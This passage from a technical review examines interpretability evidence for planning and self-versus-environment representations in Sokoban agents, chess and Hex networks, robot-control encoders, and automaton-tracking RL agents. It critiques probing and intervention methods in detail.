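The next-action channels are the last stage before the output layers, so we should expect near-perfect control from them. That control confirms the labels but provides little evidence about planning. The movement channels are the more interesting test because the network has to turn them into an action.

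Taufeeque and colleagues say the agent channels scored low because the test included steps on which the agent was pushing a box, and these channels affect behaviour only when it is not pushing. If so, edits to these channels should usually work while the agent is walking and usually fail while it is pushing. Reporting the two kinds of step separately would show whether this explains the whole shortfall.

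This explanation also needs more than a simple chain from box path to agent path to next action. If all information about a push passed through the agent channels, editing them should redirect pushes as well. Either the box channels also influence the next-action channels directly, or they restore the agent channels before the network acts. The subtraction step suggests direct influence, because the next-action channels receive input from both the box and agent channels. But the network also updates its layers nine times per move, so the box channels could have time to restore the agent channels.

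A control with random channels would help too, since any of the alternative actions counts as a success.

### Replication in four more networks

The researchers trained four more networks with different random seeds. They labelled channels automatically by how well each one predicted future movements, instead of inspecting each channel by eye. A channel received a label if its ROC AUC was above 0.95.

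The new networks had 21 to 28 box-movement channels and six to eight agent-movement channels each. All four had both short- and long-term channels, and three or four next-action channels of each type. The extension kernels also appeared in every network, and most showed mutual suppression between directions. In the original network, this pattern was in place after about 19 million of the two billion training steps.

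The replication makes it unlikely that path channels are an accident of one training run, but it covers only what the channels predict and how they connect, not the ablations or the edits. All five networks also share an architecture in which each channel is already laid out like the board. The researchers acknowledge that other architectures might learn a different algorithm.

The number of channels of each type also depends on the labeling method. On the original network, automatic labeling gave 31 box channels and seven agent channels, compared with 20 and ten by eye. The automatic method may find more box channels because a channel that responds to several things can pass the threshold for one of them.

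### Do probes find causes or only correlations?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the representation the earlier probes found predicts the plan but does not cause the agent's behaviour. They argue that the probes put weight both on the path channels and on channels that merely correlate with them.

This could happen if, for example, two channels, A and B, always had the same activity but only A affected the agent's moves. Suppose one probe reads A, another reads B, and a third reads their average. All three make identical predictions. The smallest edit that raises a probe's reading by 1 is to add 1 to A for the first probe, 1 to B for the second, and 1 to both for the third. The first and third edits steer the agent equally well, while the second has no effect on its moves.

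The training method can affect which of these probes a researcher gets. The 2024 probes were trained with an L1 penalty, which is based on the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum is the same for all three probes in the example, so the penalty does not discourage the one that reads only B. A penalty on squared weights would favour the average.

The measured scores support the criticism more for the agent's path than for the boxes' paths. The box probe scored 82.5% and the box channels 86.3%, with overlapping margins of error (2.5 and 2.1 points), and the 2024 study described the box probe as strongly causal. The gap is much larger for the agent's path, where the probe scored 20.7% and the channels 53.2%. Some of that gap may come from level difficulty, because the probe figures repeat the 2024 results on hard levels, whereas the channel tests seem to have used medium-difficulty ones.

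Bush and colleagues' probe vectors, by contrast, diverted the agent onto a longer path in at least 90% of cases in every layer. But they edited a whole path and looked at the agent's route, whereas the 2024 study edited one square and looked at the next move.

The 2024 researchers suggest that their edits may have failed because activations at other squares still contained contradictory information. When they stopped editing, the network usually found a better plan and followed it.

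The designed levels also made the task easier, because a change of path did not conflict with any push. Bush and colleagues used 200 levels of each type, but these came from only 25 designs, each in eight orientations. The 2024 researchers call such levels toy levels and regard their own test on 24,000 data points from hard levels as more rigorous. Their test is broader, but it can't show that the probe's direction has no effect, because the unedited parts of the plan may have outweighed it.

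The strength of the edits is a less likely explanation, because both teams tried a range of strengths. Bush and colleagues found that vectors that were too weak or too strong worked less well. It may matter more that Bush and colleagues read and edited the cell state, whereas the path channels are in the hidden state. These are the two sets of values that each recurrent layer carries forward. In the network with path channels, replacing the cell state with its average at the start of each step reduced performance by 21.3%, while doing the same to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level. The two studies also used separately trained networks, so the cell state may have been more important in one than in the other.

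Bush and colleagues successfully steered the agent with probe vectors, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that probe directions are not causal. Path channels do seem to give more precise control over single moves, especially the agent's own. A fair comparison would run both tests on probe vectors and path channels from the same network, with edits of matched size. If the probe vectors redirect whole routes but fail on single moves, the earlier results differ mainly because the tests differ. If the path channels succeed at both tests and the probe vectors at neither, the criticism of probes is right for that network.

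### How separate the agent is from its environment

The next action has the most clearly separate representation. It occupies eight channels, and editing them changes the agent's move almost every time. Channel L0H26 mostly represents the agent's current position, and L1H22 responds only to targets, so the network holds this fact about the agent and this fact about the environment in different channels. The evidence that the network uses the position signal is indirect, because it comes from the network's connections. A direct test would move the signal to another square on the planned path and check whether the agent makes the move planned for that square.

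The agent's future path is represented less distinctly. The researchers describe four of the ten agent-movement channels as covering only moves without a push, while at least three others include pushes. Some overlap with box movement is unavoidable, since a push moves both the agent and the box.

The 29 combined channels are so named because they mix directions, and they don't necessarily mix agent and box. According to the detailed labels, about a dozen respond only to box movements, such as pushes to the left and pushes down. At least four do mix agent and box. L1H8, for instance, rises where the agent will move down and falls where a box will. The two could still be separable, because an experimenter could edit several of these channels together, as with the sum and difference in the corridor. The researchers edited groups of channels according to their labels and measured the agent's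 action, but they did not report whether an edit to the agent's path left the boxes' paths unchanged.

There is also some evidence that the boxes' paths depend on the agent's position when they need not. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changed the network's plan in ways unrelated to finding the best solution.

The network represents walls less separately than any other part of the environment. No group in the inventory represents them, and they appear mainly as negative activity in the path channels. L1H25 responds the same way to walls and to squares outside the plan. A square that a box cannot enter can therefore look much like one that the agent does not plan to use. This makes it even less clear whether the NEVER vector that Bush and colleagues added along the shorter path marked that path as unwanted or as blocked.

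## Chess networks: a player's own future moves without a body on the board

Unlike a Sokoban agent, which occupies one square of its board, a chess player has no position on the board. The player's own state consists of the pieces it controls, up to 16, and the moves it will make. The opponent's pieces and moves belong to the environment. Looking ahead involves both, because each of the player's future moves answers a reply it expects from the opponent. A probe that finds the next few moves in a network may be detecting the moves the player will make, or only the best moves in the position.

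### What the training and the input supply

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (Leela) each combine a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations before every move. The network's policy output gives each legal move a probability and guides the search toward promising ones. Its value output predicts the result of the game from the positions the search reaches.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained AlphaZero from random weights through self-play, with 800 search simulations per move. Training moves the policy toward the moves that the search ranked highly and the value estimate toward the game's final result. That result is the only reward, and it affects the policy through the search. Training therefore favours a policy that predicts the search's results.

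In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version of Leela trained in a similar way, but on searches run with an earlier Leela network. They removed the search and examined the network alone, as do the other chess studies here. A slightly smaller Leela network without search has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs.

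Jenner and colleagues also fine-tuned Leela to play without its usual record of earlier positions. The fine-tuned network therefore cannot carry a plan from one move to the next, as the DRC can in Sokoban. If it represents a future move, it has to compute that move again when the time comes to play it.

Both networks receive the board as a set of 8×8 grids, one for each type of piece on each side. The sides are labeled "player" and "opponent" rather than White and Black, and the board is turned so that the player's side is always in the same place. The input therefore already separates the player's pieces from the opponent's, and a probe could find this distinction in an untrained network. During self-play, one network moves for both sides, so a white rook is the player's on one turn and the opponent's on the next. In ordinary Pong, the player always has the right-hand paddle, so a probe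 can't distinguish a representation of "the player's paddle" from one of "the right-hand paddle". Chess avoids this ambiguity, but only because the input identifies which pieces the network controls.

A network that plays Othello shows that this division can also arise without such help. It learned to predict the next move from only the list of moves so far, without any reward, so it serves as a comparison for the agents here. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could read the board from the network's activations once they labelled each disc as mine or theirs, relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. To see why the labels matter, let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it does not, and let c be 1 if that player is Black and −1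 if White. The disc's colour is then mc. If m and c are independent and each value is equally likely, mc is uncorrelated with both, so a linear probe given only m and c could not predict the colour.

### Concept probes on AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for chess concepts, each a number or a yes-or-no fact that a program can compute from the position. They took 93 from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote another 116 themselves. The positions came from 100,000 recorded human games, so the test data stayed the same while AlphaZero's play changed.

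They fitted linear probes after each of the network's 20 blocks and at many points in a million training steps. Each block has 16,384 activations, and a penalty on the probe's weights limited how many it could use. The earliest networks in the series serve as untrained controls. They also fitted some probes to the raw input and others to predict random numbers.

Many concepts became easier to decode starting at about 32,000 training steps, roughly when the network's choice of openings changed quickly. After 64,000 steps, a probe on the tenth block could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position with an R² above 0.75. Probe scores for some concepts, including the balance of threats, peaked in an early block and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues infer that later blocks either discard this information after using it or store it in a non-linear form.

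Many of the concepts come in pairs, such as whether the player can capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent can capture the player's. For the Stockfish concepts, however, McGrath and colleagues focus on totals, which are one side's value minus the other's. As in the corridor, a probe for this difference cannot show whether the network stores the two sides' values separately.

Material is the summed value of a side's pieces. Probes could read either side's piece count from the raw input and from every block at every stage of training. They could predict the difference in material between the two sides only after training, even though the difference between two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. McGrath and colleagues attribute this to the penalty on the weights.

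The sides' similar strength probably contributes too. If each side's material has variance V and the correlation between them is 0.95, the difference has a variance of only 0.1V. If the probes for the two sides make independent errors with variance 0.05V, each has an R² of 0.95, but subtracting their predictions gives an error variance of 0.1V, so R² for the difference is zero. In this case, then, the two sides were already separate before training, and training made a comparison of them easier to read.

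Probes also accurately detected the opponent's threats, including threats to capture the player's queen or deliver immediate checkmate. Accuracy for the checkmate threat rose throughout the network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero models its opponent's potential moves and their consequences. But they define the checkmate threat by what the opponent could do if the player passed its turn. The threat is therefore part of the current position, and detecting it does not show which reply the network expects to its next move.

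McGrath and colleagues also searched without predefined concepts, by breaking down each block's activations into 36 recurring patterns. In the first block, one pattern marked short diagonal moves available to the player, and another marked those available to the opponent. A pattern in the third block counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. This is the study's best evidence that the network represents the two sides' moves separately. However, these patterns only show possible moves, which can be calculated in a few steps from an input that already lists the two sides' pieces separately. McGrath and colleagues did not intervene on the patterns, and they warn that such interpretations need quantitative tests.

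### Probes and play in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, compared probe results with behaviour in an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex on a 9×9 board. Players take turns filling cells, and the first to connect their two edges of the board with a chain wins. A basic pattern is the bridge, in which two pieces can be joined through either of two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other.

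To probe for nine patterns, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards per pattern. As a control, they shuffled the cells of every board in the same way, which kept the information but destroyed the geometry that makes a pattern useful. They then subtracted the probes' accuracy on shuffled boards from their accuracy on real ones. For most of the behavioural tests, they built 100 boards per pattern on which the agent would win if it used the pattern correctly and lose otherwise.

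By the end of training, the agent passed the tests for all the useful patterns. It did worse on patterns involving cells that no longer affect the result, still making pointless moves in 25% of the tests. The probes also scored lower for these patterns. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent has no reason to avoid wasted moves when they do not change who wins. This kind of behavioural failure may therefore reflect the reward more than a gap in what the network could represent.

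The agent's behaviour began to improve before the probe scores did, which its search could explain. In a forced position, the search can find the right reply by trying moves, and the policy later learns that reply by imitating the search. The policy alone did start passing the tests later than the search. A fair comparison with a probe therefore requires testing the network's behaviour without search.

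The Hex probes do not show whether the agent represents a bridge as its own or its opponent's. On the boards that Lovering and colleagues generated, the pattern belonged to one player and the random extra pieces to the other, so a probe never had to distinguish the two cases. They also did not test whether changing the representation of a pattern would change the agent's move.

### Selecting chess puzzles that need look-ahead

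Jenner and colleagues did make such changes in Leela. They count each turn by either side as one move, so the first and third moves belong to the player and the second to the opponent. One of their puzzles goes as follows:

| Move | Side | What happens | Landing square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, the player | a knight offers itself for capture | g6 |
| 2 | Black, the opponent | a pawn takes the knight | g6 |
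| 3 | White, the player | a rook gives checkmate | h4 |

The puzzles came from a set of 900,000 on Lichess, each with a recorded best line. About 22,500 remained after filtering for those where a much smaller network gave no more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the line, while Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%. The smaller network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was a predictable line to look for.

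This selection favours positions that simple rules of thumb cannot solve. The player's moves have to be hard for a small network to find, while the opponent's reply has to be fairly easy. In 83% of the puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece.

### Activation patching and attention heads

Leela is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate activation vector for each of the 64 squares. Activation patching measures how much Leela's choice of move depends on one of these vectors. Jenner and colleagues made an altered copy of each puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or moving a piece. They chose alterations that made Leela stop choosing the correct first move but hardly affected the small network. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered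 copy.

They measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. In early layers, the altered square mattered most, as expected, since the two inputs differed only there. In late layers, the landing square of the first move mattered most, and Leela computes its output from that square. In the middle layers, the landing square of the third move became important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than these three, the largest effect averaged 0.55.

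Patching replaces everything that Leela stores about a square, so this result alone does not show that Leela stores a future move there. In the example, h4 might matter because Leela represents that a check from there would be fatal, whichever piece gives it. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked at how information leaves the square.

Attention heads copy information between squares, and each head has a weight for every pair of squares. The head that mattered most, L12H12, often carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that one weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, which would take a probability of 50% to 18%. This typically had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together, but not in puzzles where the first two moves landed on different squares, so the head may be specialised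 for sacrifices.

Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of its landing square, except to the square where the rook had started. They did the same for knights and bishops, using puzzles whose best line went beyond the third move. In 60% of these, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect. This specificity is good evidence that Leela uses the consequences of the third move to choose the first.

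### Decoding the move two turns ahead

The probe for the third move compares pairs of squares, much as an attention head does. Let h₁ be the activations at the first move's landing square and h_y those at some other square y. The probe gives y the score (Uh_y)·(Vh₁), where U and V are learned matrices, and picks the square with the highest score. Applied to activations after layer 12, it found the third move's landing square in 92% of test puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece will come from.

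An observation baseline would also be useful, because a model trained on about 16,000 of these puzzles might learn regularities such as where checkmates tend to occur. The selection of puzzles offers some reassurance, since the small network gave the third move a probability of no more than 10% even when it saw the board after the first two moves. But that network had learned to play ordinary chess, so its low probabilities show little about what a model trained on these puzzles could infer from the board.

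### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. On one set of seven-move puzzles, probes became less accurate with each further move. They decoded the seventh move only weakly, though still better than probes on a random network did.

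Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves share a landing square. The same three patterns seemed to matter wherever they appeared in a line:

| Player's move, reply, player's next move | What it usually means | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | the opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | strong |
| A, B, C | all three moves land on different squares | moderate |
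| A, C, C | the player captures the piece that just replied | weak |

L12H12 followed these patterns too, which suggests that Leela reuses one mechanism for different distances into the future. L12H12 mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, and another head, L12H17, mattered more in other lines.

Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two good lines, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to begin the other. Its choice therefore depends on follow-ups in both lines, as one would expect if it compares alternatives, even though it can play at most one of those follow-ups.

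### When the network finds a line and plays another

Leela sometimes plays an inferior line. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used the logit lens to find the top-ranked move at each layer. This method disables all later layers and passes the layer's activations to the policy output. In what they call forgotten puzzles, an intermediate layer ranks the correct first move highest, but the full network chooses another.

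They used almost the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. They also required that Leela play the rest of the winning line correctly if someone made the first move for it.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles to check whether an intermediate layer had favoured the right move by luck. The third move's landing square was again unusually important in the middle and late layers. Probes found the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Removing the single L12H12 weight again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. The correct move still ranked first after the last attention step in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, so the switch to a wrong move usually came in the network's final calculation.

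The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela chose a quiet move instead. In 97.0% of cases, however, Leela's own value output rated the position after the correct move above the one after the chosen move.

Sandmann and colleagues propose that a learned preference for safe play overrides the look-ahead. To test this, they computed the direction in the activations that would make Leela's policy emphasize reducing the opponent's threats more, then shifted a late layer's activations in the opposite direction. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the shift raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above the result for random directions. However, Leela failed 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

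With the shift, Leela solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set, but also 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Part of the benefit therefore comes from making Leela more aggressive on a test where aggressive moves are often right. The override explanation predicts the higher rate for forgotten puzzles, although these puzzles may also have been closer to being solved in the first place.

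The training objective does not seem to be the cause. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on forgotten puzzles, and it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits. They suggest that the preference for safety works well in the positions Leela trained on, but carries over to rare positions where it does not.

A network can therefore represent a future move, and use it in its calculations, without going on to make that move. On a forgotten puzzle, Leela's final choice is no longer the correct first move, so the decoded third move belongs to a line that Leela will not play. The probe also has to start from the landing square of the correct first move, which can't be taken from Leela's final choice. The probe shows how the moves of a possible line are connected, but not that Leela has settled on that line.

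This affects what the original 92% means. The Sokoban labels recorded the moves the agent went on to make, whereas the chess labels come from the puzzle's solution and would be the same for any player. On solved puzzles, the solution matches Leela's own future moves because Jenner and colleagues selected the puzzles that way. The two differ on forgotten puzzles, where one could train a second probe to predict Leela's next move in the line it does choose. If that probe also succeeded, Leela would represent its actual future as well as the best line, and researchers could edit these representations to test which one determines its move.

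### Separating the player's moves from the opponent's

In the patching experiments, only the player's future moves had a clear effect. Jenner and colleagues found no comparable role for the landing square of the second move, which is the opponent's reply, even in puzzles where that square differed from the first move's. Cruz likewise found no type of puzzle in which a separate square for the second or fourth move had a significant direct role. Yet Cruz's probes suggest that Leela contains information about these replies.

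This apparent split between the player and the opponent could instead come from the design of the experiments. The selection rules made the opponent's replies easy to find, so Leela may not have needed much calculation to find them. The measure also records only falls in the log odds of the correct first move. As Jenner and colleagues point out, suppressing the opponent's best reply need not make that move look worse. The weak effect of the A, C, C pattern could have a similar cause. In that pattern, the opponent's reply and the player's capture land on the same square, so patching it may remove a reason against the first move as well as a reason for it.

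*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison of what probes can decode, though it studies an image generator rather than a chess engine. The model learned to draw its own next move on a picture of the board. Probes on its activations predicted the squares of the opponent's reply and of the player's follow-up as separate targets. The researchers left out squares that earlier moves had used, so a probe could not succeed just by finding the move the model was drawing. Both targets were easier to predict from the model's activations than from any baseline, including a description of the board with the true first move added.

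Probes can decode both the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up from this model, but the model may not represent the two moves separately. A single signal marking the squares that matter in the coming line would help both probes. If the model relied on such a signal, the probe for the opponent's reply would often pick the squares of the player's follow-up by mistake. Counting those mistakes would be a simple check.

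To test whether Leela uses an expected reply, an experimenter needs positions where the reply changes what the player should do. Suppose a tempting first move loses to exactly one reply, and Leela avoids that move. The experimenter could replace the activations at the reply's landing square with those from a similar position where the reply is impossible. If Leela avoids the move because it represents the reply, it should now play the losing move. Patching the landing square of the player's own follow-up in the same way should not have this effect.

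## Training conditions that make an agent's state readable

Leela's input lists the player's pieces separately from the opponent's. Most agents' inputs don't separate the agent from its surroundings in this way, and these agents are rewarded for results, whether or not their networks represent the two separately. Some researchers have made this separation a training requirement. Others have varied the task, the learning algorithm and the inputs to find out when the state a network needs to track can be read from its activations.

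### Training part of a code to locate the robot

Gmelin, Bahl and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RL via Disentangled Environment and Agent Representations*, introduced a method called SEAR. An encoder turns a camera image X, which shows both the robot and its surroundings, into a vector, and SEAR splits this vector into two codes, z_R and z. One decoder receives only z_R and predicts a mask M of the robot, a picture in which each pixel is 1 if it shows the robot and 0 otherwise. A second decoder receives only z and redraws the whole image. The training loss has three parts:

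L = L_critic + c₁L_recon + c₂L_mask

L_critic is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss for estimating future reward. L_recon is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction. L_mask is the sum over pixels of −[M log P + (1 − M) log(1 − P)], where M is the mask and P is the predicted probability that the pixel shows the robot. The policy needs the mask only during training.

Gmelin and colleagues tested SEAR on 18 simulated tasks with five robots. Ten were tabletop tasks, three took place in a kitchen, three used a robot hand, and two had a random background image in each episode. SEAR matched or beat the best alternative on every task and learned faster on many. When the researchers trained one policy on 50 tasks together, SEAR only matched the alternatives.

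Dividing the vector seems to help. Performance fell when the researchers kept the mask loss but left the vector undivided. Supplying the mask as an extra input also worked less well than SEAR, so the additional information alone does not explain the benefit.

However, the losses do not require the two codes to be separate. The code z has to redraw the whole image, including the robot, so it must contain information about the robot too. Nothing penalises z_R for containing information about objects, and it sometimes has to contain it, because a kettle in front of the gripper changes which pixels belong to the mask.

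The paper's only direct evidence of separation is a set of pictures showing where the encoder's last convolutional layer is active. Some of that layer's 32 channels respond mainly to the robot and others mainly to objects. Gmelin and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show full disentanglement, because the next layer can combine the channels in any way. A stronger test would be to train probes to predict the objects' positions from z_R and the robot's joint angles from z, on scenes where the robot and objects are placed independently.

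### Penalising overlap between the codes

DEAR, which Pore, Muradore and Dall'Alba (2024) introduced in *DEAR*, drops the image reconstruction, so its environment code no longer has to contain the robot. It keeps the mask loss for the agent code z_A and adds a penalty on the overlap between z_A and the environment code z_E:

L = L_RL + αL_mask + βL_dis

L_RL is the reinforcement-learning loss, and L_dis is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two codes, which is zero when they are perpendicular. Pore and colleagues report that DEAR needed at least 25% less experience than SEAR on three tasks with distracting backgrounds, and about 10% less than the alternatives on two kitchen tasks.

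They also measured the overlap directly. The cosine was about 0.1 for SEAR and practically zero for DEAR. But a cosine of 0.1 already corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, and even a cosine of exactly zero would not show that the codes contain different information. Suppose that the robot's position is p and the two codes are:

- z_A = (p, 0)
- z_E = (0, p)

The codes are perpendicular for every p, yet each contains the robot's full position. Now suppose the codes are (a, 1) and (e, 1), where a is a fact about the agent and e is an unrelated fact about the environment. These codes share no information, but their cosine is usually not zero. The cosine also depends on how the units of the two codes are paired, which is arbitrary. Pore and colleagues did not train a probe to check whether z_E still contained the robot's position.

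Their ablations suggest that the mask matters more than the penalty. Compared with the basic algorithm, the agent did no better with the penalty alone, better with the mask loss alone, and best with both. A simpler explanation for much of the gain is therefore that the mask loss makes the encoder focus on the robot. A toy experiment by Gmelin and colleagues, in which a simulated point had to reach a goal, fits this explanation. When information about the environment was noisier than information about the agent, giving the point a separate code for its own state reduced its final distance from the goal from 1.35 to 1.09. Otherwise the separate code made little difference.

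Neither method needs accurate masks. Gmelin and colleagues found that SEAR's performance fell only slightly on two tasks with noisy or approximate masks. Pore and colleagues saw no drop for DEAR, even after relabelling 80% of the robot's pixels at random as background. This is not very surprising, because if the noise changes from image to image, the best prediction is 0.2 for each robot pixel and 0 everywhere else, which still outlines the robot perfectly. Gmelin and colleagues made their approximate masks by shrinking, enlarging and blurring the originals. These masks are a harder test because they distort the outline itself.

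Both papers mainly show that training with a mask improves control, which doesn't establish that the agent code z_A and the environment code z_E are separate. Success on the tasks with random backgrounds doesn't establish this either, because a policy can succeed by ignoring the background. A more direct test would combine z_A from one scene with z_E from another. If the codes are separate and the policy uses both, the robot should move as if its arm were in the first scene's position among the second scene's objects.

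### Predicting the effects of actions without remembering them

A network might also learn to represent its own actions because doing so helps it predict what happens next. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, studied this possibility in a GRU with 192 hidden units. Ye trained the network mainly to predict a signal rather than to earn reward, so it serves as a comparison for reinforcement-learning agents. The signal usually had four channels, and an action *a* added 2*a* to the first channel.

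In the experiments on memory, bursts of action alternated with quiet periods. Ye labelled each time step ACTIVE during a burst, TRAILING for the next 50 steps, and QUIET after that. Three figures from the paper describe how readable the actions were, but they answer different questions:

| Result | What it measures | How Ye trained the network |
|---|---|---|
| 94.9% | accuracy at telling whether an action is under way | with labels at first, then with all weights frozen |
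| 70% | accuracy of a linear probe for the same question | without labels |
| 12.3% | share of TRAILING steps that a probe identifies | with labels for the three classes |

Ye concludes that the network can compensate for its own actions while keeping little readable trace of having acted. The evidence for compensation comes from other experiments, including one in which a predictor that received the current action had 80.7% less error than one that did not. But the predictor that received the action only has to add 2a to its forecast for one channel, which requires no memory of earlier actions. So we should expect that a network could predict well without recording that it had just acted.

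The 12.3% is also weaker evidence of missing information than it seems, because it is a recall score. A classifier may rarely predict an uncommon class even when the activations contain information about it. Suppose 10% of steps are TRAILING, and for some activations the probability is 40% for TRAILING and 60% for QUIET. A classifier that picks the likelier class still predicts QUIET, so its recall for TRAILING on these steps is zero. Ye's non-linear probe had a recall of 1.4%, which Ye attributes to its always choosing the most common class. Probing a slow running average of the network's activity gave a recall of up to 34%, so the information was not entirely absent.

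The training procedure may explain some of the forgetting. Ye updated the hidden state without tracking gradients through time, so an error 30 steps after a burst could not directly change how the network had stored it. The actions were also random and came from outside the network, so nothing marked them as the network's own.

Recall rose to 56.5% when Ye gave the network a running trace of its actions, τ(t) = 0.95τ(t − 1) + 0.05|a(t)|. Ye calls this input proprioception and concludes that a network needs such a channel to represent its recent actions explicitly. But the trace already contains most of the information the probe must recover. Once a burst ends, the trace falls by 5% per step, to 60% after ten steps and 8% after 50. A probe given only the trace might do as well as one that read the hidden state. The improvement therefore shows that the network passes on a memory that Ye supplied,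 as a robot's network passes on joint angles from its sensors.

The 94.9% comes from a comparison between two networks. One computed its actions from its own hidden state. In the other, Ye replaced the actions with random noise that had the same mean, variance and autocorrelation. Training with labels brought the first network's accuracy to 95.3% and the second's to 91.9%. Ye then stopped this training, froze all the weights and ran both networks for another 5,000 steps. The first network's accuracy was still 94.9%, but the second's had fallen to 53.9%. Ye concludes that a network keeps a representation of its actions only if the representation helps it predict.

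A frozen network cannot forget, however, because its weights no longer change. A likelier reason for the fall is that the second network's accuracy during training depended on constant updating. Bursts and quiet periods last for many steps, so a classifier that learns from the correct label at every step can do well by following recent labels, even if the activations contain little information, but it loses that advantage when its weights are frozen. One could check this explanation by testing both networks on new data with frozen weights, before and after a further period of training without labels.

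Most of Ye's results also come from a single random seed. Ye added a fully connected layer to test whether its units would separate into one set for the network's own effects and another for the rest of the world, but the two sets overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

### A task with a known hidden state

Allchin asked when reward alone makes a network track a state it must remember. Each task hides a finite automaton, a set of states with a rule that gives the next state for every symbol. At each step, the agent has a one-half chance of choosing the next symbol; otherwise, the environment draws one at random. The agent sees each symbol, whether it controls the current step, and how much time is left. It earns a reward of 1 if the automaton finishes in an accepting state and 0 if not.

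In the parity task, for example, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and the agent wins if the final number is even. If the agent controls the last step and knows the state, it can always win. If the environment controls that step, the agent wins half the time. The best possible success rate is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Random play wins half the time, or 0.67 of the best possible rate.

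Allchin calculated the best rate for every task in a similar way, working backwards from the last step:

V(q, r) = c max_a V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − c) mean_a V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

V(q, r) is the chance of winning from state q with r steps left, c is the probability that the agent controls a step, and δ(q, a) is the state that follows q after symbol a. The reward figures below are shares of this optimum.

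Allchin probed the network's activations both while the agent played (on-policy) and during random play (off-policy), because an agent may keep the automaton in a few states, which makes its state easier to guess. In a task based on remainders after division by five, the probe achieved 0.48 of the possible improvement over guessing during on-policy play, but only 0.26 during off-policy play. Allchin also trained the same type of GRU directly on the correct states, and it reached 100% accuracy, so the architecture could not be the cause of a failure under reinforcement learning.

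### When reward was enough

The choice of algorithm made a large difference. The table compares PPO with A2C, a simpler algorithm. The probe gap is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state.

| Task | Training | Reward | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | A2C | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Parity | A2C, five times longer | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Parity | PPO | 0.79 | 0.13 |
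| Remainder after division by 3 | A2C | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Remainder after division by 3 | A2C, five times longer | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Remainder after division by 3 | PPO | 0.96 | 0.34 |

A representation that is missing after a short training run may appear later, as it did for remainders after division by three. But longer training did not help A2C with parity.

Allchin found that whether the automaton is a permutation automaton often predicts failure before training begins. In a permutation automaton, no symbol sends two different states to the same next state, so the automaton never discards its history. Parity is an example, because a 1 swaps even and odd and a 0 leaves them unchanged. An automaton whose state is just the last symbol discards everything before it, so the agent needs to remember very little.

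Among 153 new automata, the on-policy probes failed, recovering less than half of the possible improvement, for 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the other 50. Off-policy probes failed for 93 of the permutation automata. Most of the agents for which probes failed also earned little reward, so they are not cases of skilled play without a state. Only two of the 106 agents for which on-policy probes failed earned at least 85% of the best possible reward.

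The likely reason is that random symbols hide the effect of an early choice. In parity, a single random symbol after the agent's move makes even and odd equally likely. If the agent does not react to later symbols, its move affects the result only if it also controls every later step. With ten steps left, the probability of that is 1 in 1,024, so the reward carries almost no information about the early move. Allchin proves a more general bound for policies that do not yet react to later symbols. The bound explains why learning starts slowly but does not rule out learning.

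More informative observations considerably increased both reward and the probe gap. Allchin added a symbol to the division-by-five task that revealed the true state 10% of the time and was otherwise random. This gave a reward of 0.90 and a probe gap of 0.38. Also training the network to predict the symbol raised these to 0.93 and 0.47. When the symbol was always random, the reward was 0.50 and the probe gap was 0.14.

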